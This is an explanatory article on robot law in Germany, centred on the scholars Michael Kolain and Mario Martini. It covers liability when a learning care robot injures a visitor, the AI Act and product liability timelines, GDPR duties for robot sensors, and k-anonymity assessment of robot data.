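# Michael Kolain and Mario Martini on robot law and the regulation of autonomous systems

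## Who Kolain and Martini are, and which laws apply to a robot in Germany

Robot law is the set of rules that determine who is responsible for a machine's actions, what the machine may record and who may use it. Germany has no single statute on robots. A robot that lifts a patient, films a shopping street or climbs a staircase for the police falls under rules on damages, product safety, data protection and policing, most of which legislators wrote for other purposes. Michael Kolain and Mario Martini are German legal scholars who have studied how such rules apply when software makes the decisions. They were colleagues for several years at the German Research Institute for Public Administration in Speyer.

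### From Speyer to Munich and Berlin

Martini specialises in public law, which governs relations between the state and its citizens. He wrote his doctorate in Mainz on environmental law, qualified for a professorship at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg, taught in Munich until April 2010 and later held a chair at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. From 2016 he headed the Speyer research institute's programme on the transformation of the state in the digital age. He became the institute's deputy director in 2017 and joined the federal government's Data Ethics Commission in July 2018, according to the profile *Prof. Dr. Mario Martini* from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum.

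Martini is now a professor of law and digitalisation at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a university of the German armed forces. He took up the post in July 2024 according to one university page, *Prof. Mario Martini*, and in October 2024 according to another, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. jur. Mario Martini*. He still heads a research area in Speyer, now called "Digital Transformation in the Rule of Law".

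Kolain was the scientific coordinator of Martini's research unit. According to RAILS's profile *Michael Kolain*, he began work as an adviser on digital policy in the German parliament in October 2022. The profile is undated, so it is unclear whether he still holds that post in December 2026. His listed interests include robotics, artificial intelligence, blockchain and the digital side of public administration.

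Outside Speyer, Kolain and Martini are connected through the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS). Eight people, nearly all of them lawyers, founded the association in August 2017, with its seat in Hannover. Kolain sits on its executive board and Martini on its board of trustees, which gives advice and looks after the quality of the projects. RAILS wants a legal framework that makes technical development easier while preventing discrimination and protecting democratic principles.

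In April 2026 the association brought the We Robot conference to Berlin. Scholars and practitioners have met at the conference since 2012 to discuss the law, ethics and policy of robots, until then at North American universities. The organisers of We Robot called the Berlin meeting of 23 to 25 April the first full European edition and made comparing countries' approaches to regulation a major focus. They announced Kolain as host of a webinar ten days before the conference with Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University. Kolain's role was to question Hartzog about the argument he makes with his co-author Jessica Silbey, that AI by its design wears down institutions such as courts, universities and the press.

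Two texts carry both men's names, and neither is about robots. One is a two-page piece in the October 2017 issue of the magazine *KOMMUNAL*, which CAIS's *Digital (North Rhine-Westphalian) municipality* lists under the English title "Who owns the smart city?". The other is *Automatisch erlaubt?* ("Automatically permitted?"), a 2020 German study that Martini, Jonas Botta, David Nink and Kolain wrote for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation. It examines five algorithmic systems.

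Martini and Kolain wrote their other relevant works separately. Martini's *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019) is an expert report in German for the federation of German consumer organisations on how the state might supervise algorithmic decisions. His German book *Blackbox Algorithmus* appeared the same year. Kolain worked on the book intensively, and an earlier German article by Martini, which grew out of the same research for the federal justice ministry, thanks Kolain first. Kolain is not a named author of the book, however, so the views Martini takes in it are Martini's own. Kolain's 2022 English article with two co-authors, on measuring whether data are anonymous, deals more directly with robots.

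### Five algorithms tested against existing law

*Automatisch erlaubt?* best shows how the Speyer group works. Martini and colleagues take software that has attracted public attention, mostly abroad, and ask whether a German authority or company could lawfully run it. They check it against the basic rights in the constitution, the special statutes of the field, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the processing of personal data. Four of the five cases come from the public sector.

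France distributes university places through software called Parcoursup. In their chapter on it, Martini and Botta see no legal bar in principle to a similar system in Germany, as long as the legislature sets the criteria and these do not favor applicants for where they live or how much money they have. The software could decide alone only if a statute expressly allowed it, because Article 22 of the GDPR otherwise forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing.

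Arizona State University's eAdvisor recommends courses to students and blocks those who ignore its recommendations from choosing further courses. Such software would not be allowed in Berlin and Brandenburg, because their university acts reserve subject advice for professors. Universities in other German states could use it as an aid if they had a legal basis for processing the data. Students' consent could provide that basis, but only if those who refuse suffer no disadvantage.

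On predictive policing, the forecasting of crime from data, Martini and Nink distinguish forecasts about places from forecasts about people. German forces at the time predicted burglaries and vehicle thefts by area. These forecasts used no personal data and so stayed outside data protection law, unless the area shrank to something like a single family's house. Chicago's police gave almost 400,000 people a score between 1 and 500 for the risk of being involved in violence, whether as offender or as victim. Martini and Nink think such a list would violate the German basic right to decide about one's own data. They add, in a point that also matters for any machine on patrol, that a software forecast does not by itself amount to a danger or a suspicion in the legal sense, so an officer who orders someone to leave a place has to assess the facts personally.

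COMPAS, a US program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, fares worst in the study. German sentencing depends on individual guilt, which according to the study is impossible to capture in numbers, and a human judge must be responsible for the whole decision. Software may supply only individual elements of it, and even then the court must guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's proposal without examining it.

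The last chapter, on companies that mine social networks, is the one Martini and Kolain wrote together. They imagine an insurer whose search program finds a customer's pseudonymous forum post about depression. The insurer needs a legal basis to use the post, but they argue that a customer who has obviously made the information public can generally claim no overriding interest in keeping companies away from it. They infer this from Article 9 of the GDPR, which lifts the special ban on processing health data once the person concerned has manifestly made them public. If that holds for sensitive data, they reason, it must hold all the more for harmless data. This seems a little quick, since the ordinary weighing of interests still applies after the special ban is lifted. For people who did not choose publicity, such as those who appear in somebody else's selfie, they think the privacy interest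 usually prevails.

In the preface, the foundation concludes from the five cases that the American systems cannot simply be moved to Germany, because existing law already prevents much of what critics fear. The authors themselves call for a narrower reform. The GDPR tightly limits decisions made without any human involvement, but in their view it lacks clear rules for software that only prepares a human decision. This is a weakness, because a clerk who approves every proposal within seconds still formally counts as the person deciding.

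The study dates from January 2020, and the gap has narrowed since then. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also lists several supporting programs, including software that assists judges, as high-risk systems.

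All five programs sort people or predict what they will do. A robot may do that too when it recognises a face, but it also has a body, and a wrong movement can break someone's hip. The study does not deal with injuries.

### Why autonomy troubles the law

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a human directing each step. Autonomy comes in degrees, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy". A washing machine is automatic but hardly autonomous, because it follows a fixed sequence. A robot mower that picks its own route has some autonomy. If it also learns from experience, it may later behave in ways its maker never tested.

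A social robot is built to interact with people through speech, gesture or touch. According to *Soziale Roboter, Empathie und Emotionen*, its achievement lies less in doing a job efficiently than in dealing with people and winning their trust. Better sensors and software are making such robots more mobile and autonomous, which brings them into more places where they can do harm.

The legal difficulty is easiest to see in an accident. Wendehorst (2020), in *KI und Rechtsnormen der Haftbarkeit*, uses the example of a robot mower that runs over a child's foot. Under fault-based liability, people owe damages only if they acted intentionally or carelessly, so the child's lawyer must find a person who did something wrong. The owner switched the mower on, perhaps an hour earlier and on an empty lawn, but did not steer it towards the foot. The owner was careless only if a careful person could have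 foreseen the harm, and the more a machine adapts to its surroundings, the less anyone can foresee what it will do. The owner also has little control when the accident happens, because people buy robot mowers so that they need not stand beside them.

The child could also claim against the manufacturer, which must pay if the mower was defective, but an injury alone does not prove a defect. If nobody was careless and the mower had no defect, the child may be left without a claim. Lawyers call this a responsibility gap (*Verantwortungslücke*), meaning that a machine causes harm and no person can be held responsible under the ordinary rules.

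Autonomy does not always create such a gap. As Wendehorst points out, German traffic law makes the keeper of a car liable for damage from its operation, whether or not the keeper was at fault. So there is no gap when a self-driving car injures someone, and the argument is about whether it is fair for keepers to go on paying the insurance premiums when manufacturers will cause most of the accidents. No such rule applies to the mower. Whether a victim is compensated depends at least as much on the liability rule for that kind of machine as on how intelligent the machine is.

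German private-law scholars disagree about how serious the problem is. Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, argues that autonomous software causes a massive loss of human control, which makes gaps unavoidable, and that software agents need their own legal status. He acknowledges the prevailing view that the traditional tools are entirely sufficient. Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, replies that such a status is neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks he describes, and criticises him for treating software too much like a person. The mower example somewhat supports Auer, because making its keeper liable would close the gap without giving the mower legal status.

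### Which rules apply in December 2026

Under the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB), people must generally pay for harm they cause intentionally or carelessly. The code has no special provision for robots. Under product liability law, the manufacturer of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, and a new EU directive broadens this liability for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

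The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers any data that a robot's cameras or microphones capture about an identifiable person, and it requires a legal basis for every use of that data. It does not cover anonymous data.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. High-risk systems remain legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Disclosure duties apply to systems that talk to people or generate content, and most other AI systems face few or no duties under the Act. Under the 2024 text, a robot can become high-risk in two ways. The first is that its AI serves as a safety component in a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that an outside body must assess under EU product law. The second is that its use appears on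 a list that includes parts of policing, education and employment.

These duties begin at different times. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty directly concerns social robots. For high-risk systems, the 2024 text set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the high-risk duties do not yet apply in December 2026 to a care robot that is high-risk only because of the product rules. For the listed uses, which include policing, the duties have already begun under the original text but not under the proposed postponement.

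The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 covers physical safety, from moving parts to emergency stops. It will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027, so the older directive still governs a robot that goes on sale in December 2026. The new regulation takes account of machines that change after they leave the factory. If a machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, the manufacturer will no longer be able to certify it without an independent body.

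Police law in Germany is mostly state law, and each of the sixteen states has its own police act. Federal law governs the prosecution of crimes. When the police process personal data for policing or prosecution, a 2016 EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. The police are also bound by the constitution's statutory basis requirement (*Vorbehalt des Gesetzes*), under which the state may interfere with basic rights only if a statute allows it. They therefore need such a statute to film people with a robot, just as they do when an officer holds the camera.

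## Who pays when a care robot injures someone

### An accident in a nursing home

GARMI, a humanoid care robot from Munich, reacts to what it sees and hears, which is meant to make it easy for older people to use. According to RAILS's *Maintaining the mobility and independence of older people*, it helps with everyday activities and rehabilitation exercises. It also carries an ECG device, a blood pressure monitor and ultrasound equipment so that a doctor can treat patients remotely, and it can send the readings to medical staff in an emergency. Martin Ebers, Leon Birck and Jana Sina Schmidberger study the legal questions for RAILS, including liability under contract and under tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs outside contracts. The project page does not list Kolain as a team member.

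In this section's invented example, a nursing home buys a robot similar to GARMI that keeps learning while it works. Over several weeks the robot learns that one corridor is usually empty after lunch, and it starts taking the corner faster than it did when it was delivered. One afternoon a woman visiting her mother steps out of a room and the robot hits her. She falls and breaks her hip. Her lost earnings, costs and compensation for pain total €40,000. Nobody at the home had noticed the change in the robot's driving, and the manufacturer had never tested for it.

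### Claims against the nursing home

A contract claim would give the visitor the best starting position, because under § 280 of the Civil Code the home owes damages for breaching a contractual duty unless it shows that it was not responsible for the breach. However, the home's contract is with her mother. German courts extend the protection of some contracts to outsiders who face the same danger as the contracting party and whom that party has a special interest in protecting. This gives a daughter who visits every week a reasonable argument, but it would hardly help someone delivering flowers.

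If a court accepts the argument, the home will reply that it bought a reputable robot, followed the manual and had no reason to expect the accident. This reply would not help if a human carer had caused the accident by rushing a trolley round the corner without looking. Under § 278, a party answers for the fault of the people it uses to perform its contract as if the fault were its own, so the home would have to pay however well it had trained the carer. Lawyers disagree about whether the same rule should apply to a robot, which is not a person and cannot be at fault.

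Wendehorst illustrates the dispute with the example of a bank in *Ist der Roboter haftbar?* (Forschung & Lehre, 2020). If an employee wrongly assesses a customer's credit, the bank is liable even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully. If the bank uses software for the same task, it is not liable under what Wendehorst considers the prevailing view, as long as it bought the software from a recognised company and used and monitored it according to the instructions. She doubts that this difference is acceptable and thinks the better arguments favor applying the rule on helpers to highly autonomous machines by analogy.

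Auer rejects the analogy between robots and human helpers. An employer who has to pay for a helper's mistake can try to recover the money from the helper, which gives the helper a reason to be careful that a robot doesn't have. This objection seems weak because the rule also affects the employer. A home that must pay for its robot's mistakes has a reason to limit the robot's speed. It is harder to decide what counts as a mistake. Comparing the robot with a careful carer works if it takes a corner too fast, but less well if it stops abruptly because it takes a reflection on the floor for a step, which no carer would do.

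Without a contract, the visitor can rely on § 823, the general rule on fault. She must prove that the home injured her through carelessness. People who control a source of danger have to take reasonable precautions, so she would look for a warning the staff ignored, a software update they did not install, or a decision to let the robot drive at full speed during visiting hours. If she finds something like this, she will probably win, and the robot's autonomy will hardly matter. If the staff did everything the manual required, she may lose. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, see a difficulty here, because the user of an autonomous robot cannot influence or control what it does.

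Wendehorst is more optimistic. In her view, nobody may use a dangerous machine with unpredictable behaviour near children's feet, and for this reason alone the user will usually be liable. The argument carries some weight in a building full of frail people, but taken literally it goes too far. Every learning robot is somewhat unpredictable, so a home could never use one without being careless, which would in effect be strict liability. A court seems more likely to ask whether the home restricted the robot's speed and the places where it could drive alone.

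Liability for assistants under § 831 lies between these two claims and requires no contract. If an assistant unlawfully injures someone while carrying out a task, the law presumes that the employer was careless in choosing or supervising the assistant unless the employer proves otherwise. The provision assumes a human assistant, so applying it to a robot again requires an analogy. With that analogy, the visitor would no longer have to investigate the home's internal affairs, but the home could still avoid liability by showing that it had chosen a certified model, serviced it on schedule and monitored it. If a carer was supervising the robot at the time, the visitor can base the claim on the carer's conduct instead and needs no analogy, though the home has the same defence.

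### Claims against the manufacturer

Under the Product Liability Act of 1989, the visitor has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. A robot with a body is plainly a product, but Forster and Rieder note that it is less clear whether software on its own is one. This would matter if a separate company had supplied the navigation program. They also cite the private-law scholar Gerhard Wagner for the point that when a robot runs on several pieces of software, the injured person may be unable to show which of them caused the accident.

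The robot's learning gives the manufacturer a further defence. A product is defective if, when it goes on the market, it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer will say that this robot was slow and safe on delivery and learned its unsafe behaviour in the home. The visitor can answer that a robot able to learn to take corners less safely was unsafe from the beginning. That is a good answer, but she will need an expert with access to the software to support it. The manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the robot went on the market.

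The visitor can also sue the manufacturer for carelessness under § 823. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice decided the case of a farmer whose chickens had died after a vet gave them contaminated vaccine. It held that once a defect is established, the manufacturer has to prove that it was not at fault. A manufacturer must also monitor how its products perform after the sale. If other homes had already reported robots speeding up in quiet corridors and the manufacturer did nothing, she would have a strong case. She would have to prove a defect if hers was the first such accident.

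Her claim would have been much easier if the home's minibus had hit her in the car park. The vehicle's keeper would have been strictly liable under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, so she would not have to show what the driver, or the driving software, did wrong. The keeper can generally escape liability only in cases of force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural event. Insurance is compulsory, so the €40,000 would also be available.

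German courts cannot simply extend this rule to a care robot in a corridor, because they treat strict liability as an exception that the legislature has to create for each kind of danger. Forster and Rieder therefore also rule out applying animal keepers' liability under § 833 to robots, although they mention scholars who would allow such analogies in individual cases.

### Martini's proposals

Martini, not Kolain, proposes helping the injured person by easing the burden of proof and introducing strict liability for a few uses. He set out both proposals in a 2017 article and again in his 2019 report for the consumer organisations.

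On proof, the 2019 report builds on *Blackbox Algorithmus*, citing it for the point that people who cannot see how a program works can hardly recognise what went wrong, let alone prove it in court. Martini therefore suggests proceeding in stages. The claimant first presents facts, such as test results, that make it more likely than not that the program used impermissible criteria. The company responsible must then refute this by producing logs of what the program did, proving that it supervised the system adequately, or offering other evidence against the presumed causal link.

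Martini had already described these stages in *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* (2017), but there he asked the courts to introduce them, whereas in 2019 he asks the legislature. The earlier article is also more explicit about the consequences for companies, which would have to either disclose internal material, if necessary including parts of the program code in a closed session, or pay.

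The scheme fits discrimination better than physical injuries. Martini's main examples are decisions about loans and jobs, and the 2017 article even contrasts the software it deals with with "hardware applications" such as robots, which act physically on the world. But the scheme is not hard to adapt. The visitor could have an expert drive the robot round the same corner and show that it leaves itself no time to brake. The company would then need the log from the afternoon of the accident. It helps that Martini also proposed a duty to record what a program does and, where appropriate, what it learns. He would limit the duty according to the risk, because complete records of a learning system can be extremely expensive.

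The proposal's weakness for the visitor is that the home could still defend itself by proving good supervision. Easier proof helps her if somebody made a mistake that she cannot see, but not if nobody made one.

In 2017 Martini called strict liability conceivable for particularly sensitive uses of software, such as digital medical applications and care robots. He argued that those who profit from software should also answer for its errors, especially when a system behaves in a way nobody could foresee. He wanted to combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, so that the injured person would not face a defendant who could not pay. His wording was a little firmer in 2019. Because software does not in general create the kind of danger that a car does, he considered strict liability appropriate only where there is reason to fear particularly lasting harm to life, health or similarly important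 interests. He again used care robots as his example, but the passage no longer mentions insurance.

Under such a rule the visitor would have to prove only that the robot injured her and what the injury cost. How carefully the home had chosen the robot would not matter. But the principle that those who profit should pay does not settle who is liable, since the robot saves the home work and earns the manufacturer money. *Rechtliche Aspekte sozialer Roboter* (Simmler and Zingg 2021), an expert report on Swiss law, mentions strict liability for whoever deploys the robot as one way to close the gap. That seems sensible for a nursing home, which decides where the robot drives and can buy insurance before putting it to use.

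The federal government's Data Ethics Commission, of which Martini was a member, published its opinion in October 2019. It advised against pursuing the electronic person, a legal status under which the robot itself would owe damages. It recommended that those who use autonomous systems in place of human helpers be liable as they would be for the helpers, on the model of § 278. It considered changes to the EU's product liability rules very likely to be necessary, but new forms of strict liability only a possibility. The opinion is a joint text, so it does not establish Martini's personal view on each point. Its position on § 278 is very close to that of the article by Wendehorst, one of the Commission's two chairs.

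### Should the robot itself owe the money?

The European Parliament brought the idea of an electronic person into political debate in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most autonomous robots. Forster and Rieder think the idea makes sense. They would add a third category to the Civil Code, beside natural persons and legal persons such as companies, and give robots only the rights and duties they need for dealing with people. The robot would then owe the visitor €40,000. The money could come from compulsory insurance or a fund that the manufacturer and operator pay into.

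They also report two objections from Martin Ebers, who is on the GARMI team. People cannot always tell where an AI system is located, which a register would not readily solve, and a fund may run out of money. The first objection hardly applies to a care robot, whose physical location is known, but the second applies fully. Wendehorst adds that a robot with its own assets would resemble a new type of company more than a person, and that strict liability and compulsory insurance would achieve the desired results with much less effort. Forster and Rieder consider using a company an artificial detour that brings in the problems of company law. The choice makes little difference to the visitor, because in every version people or companies have to put up the money beforehand, and if they insure the robot, they can just as well insure their own liability for it.

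Teubner's proposal is more modest than the electronic person and harder to dismiss. He wants software agents to have partial legal capacity, meaning that the law would recognise them as actors only for certain purposes. According to Auer, he wants them to count as helpers in performing a contract. Otherwise the operator can show that it breached no duty itself, and the customer bears the loss. Under his proposal, § 278 would attribute the robot's bad turn to the nursing home, which would have to pay if the mother's contract protects the visitor.

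Auer replies that liability does not depend on status. A manufacturer, for example, is liable for its products whatever its legal form. She also questions whether there is a problem to solve, because damages are the exception in private law and most accident losses stay with the person who suffers them. A visitor who trips over her own feet also receives no damages. Auer thinks the law should develop the duties of care that apply to those who program and use such systems. She expects these duties to become more objective, with rules of proof that depend on who controlled which part of the process.

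Unlike Martini, Auer and Teubner see no need at present for a special strict liability for digital systems. Auer is right that uncompensated accidents are not unusual, but her argument is less convincing for a care robot than for software in general, because the care home brings a heavy moving machine into a building for its own benefit and visitors can do little to protect themselves. Much the same is true of cars. Whether care robots injure people often enough to justify the comparison is a factual question, and Martini bases his proposal on the severity of the possible harm, not on accident figures.

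### The same accident under the new product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU rules behind the German act of 1989. It applies only to robots that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so if the manufacturer put this robot on the market in autumn 2026, the old law would still apply to an accident in 2030. A private person can't rely on a directive against a company until a national statute implements it. The German government adopted a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025.

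The visitor has a considerably stronger claim against the manufacturer if the robot reached the market after the deadline. Software counts as a product even without a device, so she can also sue the company that supplied a defective navigation program. A court deciding whether the robot was defective has to consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's provisions, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The manufacturer will find it difficult to argue that the robot became dangerous only in the home, particularly if the manufacturer still controls the software through updates.

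The rules also make her claim easier to prove. Once she has presented enough evidence to make it plausible, such as a witness and a medical report, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant material. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It presumes the same if the robot violated binding safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the accident during normal use. A robot that drives into a person standing in plain view might well meet the last condition. If a defect is established and the injury is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

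The most important rule for learning systems applies when the manufacturer has disclosed everything but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult. The visitor then only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. This is close to the stages that Martini proposed in 2017, although his proposal was aimed at companies that use software, while the directive covers those that make or supply products. The directive also keeps the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, though member states may exclude it under certain conditions.

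The nursing home is not a manufacturer, so its liability stays as it was. The European Commission had planned to change this with a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and under certain conditions they would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission proposed both directives in 2022, and the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of the German states' justice ministries, discussed them together in a report on liability for AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

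Even that directive would not have made the home liable without fault. If the visitor wants the €40,000 from the home and has no contract to rely on, she still has to show what a careful home would have done differently.

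## Privacy when a robot records the people around it

### Whom the robot records and who answers for it

A care robot needs sensors to detect a visitor in a corridor and stop for her. It uses cameras or laser scanners to map rooms and follow movement, and it needs microphones if it has to understand speech. A robot that greets residents by name must also tell faces or voices apart, and one with medical equipment, such as GARMI, takes readings from their bodies. The resident knows the robot and may have agreed to its use, but her daughter, the carer making the bed and the man delivering flowers come within range of the same sensors without having agreed to it.

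The GDPR protects the people a robot records even if the robot deletes their images after a fraction of a second, because collecting data already counts as processing. Quick deletion does make the processing much easier to justify. A laser scan that shows only that something is blocking a corridor often contains no personal data.

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In a nursing home this is normally the home. A manufacturer that only stores recordings on the home's instructions is a processor, which has fewer duties. If it also uses the recordings to improve its own software, it becomes a controller for that use. Home and manufacturer can also be joint controllers. In its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection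 authorities, cites a judgment of the EU Court of Justice under which a joint controller need not have access to the data. But a manufacturer that sells the robot and never receives any data is generally not a controller, even though its design largely determines what the robot records and the home cannot redesign the camera.

The GDPR may not apply to a family that uses a robot in its own flat, since it exempts purely personal or household activities. In 2014 the Court of Justice refused to apply this exemption to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public footpath, so using a robot that accompanies its owner to the supermarket would probably not be exempt either. The exemption also covers only the family, so a manufacturer that receives recordings from the flat must still comply with the GDPR. A nursing home cannot rely on the exemption.

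### Visitors, staff and sensitive data

The legal basis for recording the resident can be her consent or the care contract, as far as the robot's help is part of her care. A visitor has no contract with the home and does not consent by walking past a sign. The most plausible basis for recording visitors is Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest unless the interests of the person concerned outweigh it. A robot that films a visitor to steer round her and then deletes the images should meet this test. Keeping the film for months so that the manufacturer can train its next model is much harder to defend, because avoiding collisions does not require it and a visitor would not expect it.

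Staff cannot avoid the robot by staying away, and their consent is often not voluntary because they depend on their employer. If the home has a works council, § 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor employees.

The home must also inform people that the robot is recording them. In December 2025 the Court of Justice decided a case about body cameras that ticket inspectors wear on Stockholm's public transport. It held that passengers must receive the most important information immediately. The same reasoning should apply to a robot's camera, and a notice on the robot will probably help more than one at the entrance.

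Article 9 sets stricter conditions for health data and for biometric data used to identify someone. An ECG is health data, and so is a note that a resident uses a walking frame. The home may process such data when the resident's care requires it, but this exception does not cover the manufacturer's product development.

A picture of a face becomes biometric data only when software measures the face to establish who the person is. To find out whether the person at the door is a particular resident, the robot has to measure the face of whoever is standing there, including the man with the flowers. The home can ask its residents for explicit consent, but it has none from him, and a legitimate interest is not enough under Article 9. The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, which Martini and Kolain discussed in the case of the forum post, does not apply either, because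 he does not manifestly make his face public by walking in. The home could avoid the difficulty by giving residents a wristband that the robot reads instead.

### Hidden microphones and the Cayla doll

Germany bans some recording devices regardless of what their owners do with the data. Under § 8 of the Telecommunications Digital Services Data Protection Act (TDDDG), nobody may make, sell, import or own telecommunications equipment that imitates another object or is hidden inside an everyday one, if it is particularly suited to and intended for secretly listening to private conversations or taking pictures.

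In February 2017 the Federal Network Agency applied the predecessor of this rule, § 90 of the Telecommunications Act, to My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered children's questions using a microphone, a Bluetooth link to a phone and an internet service. The agency objected that the doll could transmit conversations without the parents' knowledge and that someone nearby could listen in if the manufacturer had not secured the radio link. It took the doll off the German market and told parents to destroy theirs.

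A care robot with visible cameras is hardly a disguised device. The ban poses a greater problem for a plush animal that comforts people with dementia while a hidden microphone sends sound to a server. Because § 8 targets secret listening, its maker can reduce the legal risk by adding a light or tone that shows when the microphone is transmitting, but this gives little protection to people who may not understand what the signal means.

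### Why robot makers want anonymous data

Manufacturers have good reasons to keep what their robots record. Data from hundreds of homes help them improve navigation, and after an accident a log can show why the robot hit someone. They can keep anonymous data freely, but if the data are personal, they need a legal basis, must limit how long they store them, and must respond when people ask for a copy or deletion.

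In *Anonymity Assessment*, published in the *Rutgers Computer & Technology Law Journal*, Kolain, Grafenauer and Ebers (2022) present what they call a universal tool for measuring the anonymity of data sets under the GDPR, with a special focus on smart robotics.

A measurement is attractive because the legal test is vague. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, data are anonymous if nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, taking into account objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. An engineer cannot program "reasonably likely". To turn it into a number, someone has to decide who might try to identify people, what they already know and which techniques they would use, and then estimate how often they would succeed. Someone also has to decide what success rate is low enough.

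The consultancy TechGDPR sells a service of this kind. According to TechGDPR's *Anonymity Assessment*, the service uses a methodology that Christian Grafenauer developed. The company credits only him and does not mention the article, so its procedure may differ from the article's. The consultants first look for a legal basis for the anonymisation, because anonymising personal data is itself a form of processing. They describe the technique, which may involve removing identifiers, making values less precise, adding random changes or generating synthetic data. Then they define a realistic attacker and test the result. If too much risk remains, they adjust the technique and test again, while trying to keep the data useful. They also schedule reassessments, since new methods of re-identification can undo the protection.

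Identifiers are harder to remove from a robot's recordings than from a customer file. A film of a resident walking has no name column to delete, and blurring her face leaves her gait, clothes and room visible. Encryption does not solve the problem, because anyone with the key can restore the film. The Spanish data protection authority AEPD accordingly treats encryption in *10 anonymisation misunderstandings* as a possible tool for pseudonymisation, which leaves the data personal. A more promising approach is to extract the few figures the engineers need, such as the number of falls, into a table and delete the film.

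### A table of 120 residents

In this invented example, the manufacturer receives a table without names that has one row for each of 120 care home residents. Each row gives the resident's five-year age band, wing and walking aid, and the number of falls the robot recorded in the past six months. *Anonymization Procedures for Tabular Data* (2023) calls a set of attributes like the first three a quasi-identifier. No single one of these attributes identifies anyone, but together they may match only one row, and outsiders are likely to know them from elsewhere.

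Seven age bands, four wings and four entries for walking aids, including "none", give 112 combinations, so with only 120 residents, many groups will be tiny. The smallest has one member, a woman of 97 in the garden wing who uses a wheelchair. A neighbour who knows these three facts can find her row and learn that she has fallen four times.

The manufacturer now groups the data more coarsely. It uses two age bands, under 85 and 85 or over, merges the four wings into two floors, and records only whether someone uses a walking aid. Eight combinations remain, and the smallest group, which includes the woman, has six members. Someone who knows only these three attributes has a 1/*k* chance of picking the right row from a group of *k* rows. For the woman, that probability falls from 1 to 1/6.

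One can also calculate the risk for the whole table. Someone who knows the three attributes of all 120 residents and randomly assigns each group's names to its rows will, on average, match one name correctly per group, whatever the group's size. If the original table had 60 occupied groups, the expected number of correct matches is 60, or half the residents. The coarser table has eight groups, so the expected number is eight, or just under 7% of residents.

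A table in which every group has at least *k* members is *k*-anonymous. Whether six is enough depends on the circumstances. The LMU Open Science Center's *Assessing Privacy Risks*, a tutorial for researchers, recommends groups of at least two or three, and at least five where outsiders are likely to know who took part in a study. People in a care home know who lives there, so the minimum of five is the better guide, and the coarser table narrowly meets it.

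However, group size does not measure how much the values in the falls column vary. If all six people in the woman's group have fallen four times, the neighbour learns this about her without finding her row. *Terminology on Deniability* (Bruegger, 2024) describes a health data set with large groups that covers a remote mining town with polluted drinking water. The data show that all men of working age there have severe kidney problems, so anyone who knows such a man learns about his illness. The data are not anonymous under a definition that rules out revealing anything new about him, but they are under one that allows whatever an outsider would have learned from the other men's rows if his had been missing.

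Additional columns can undo the coarser grouping. If the table also contains exact walking speeds, or the times at which each resident met the robot, almost every row becomes unique again, and a carer who remembers who was in the corridor at five past two can find that person's row. Bruegger warns against assessments that concentrate on a large *k* and neglect such columns. Repeated releases can also identify people. If a new resident moves in and next month's table has one extra row while the others are unchanged, the extra row must be hers. The safer table also leaves out information the manufacturer wanted, because it no longer shows in which wing people fall most often.

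### Does an objective method exist?

Bruegger works for the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein, which takes part in AnoMed, a research project on anonymisation. In a later report for the project, *Strategies to manage the risk of re-identification*, Bruegger (2025) denies that any objective method for assessing anonymity exists. Bruegger argues by analogy with information security, where a tester can prove that a system has a weakness by exploiting it, but cannot prove that it has none, because undiscovered attacks may exist. Re-identification is similar. *k*-anonymity once counted as the state of the art, until researchers showed that it also needed sufficient variety within each group, and later work exposed further weaknesses.

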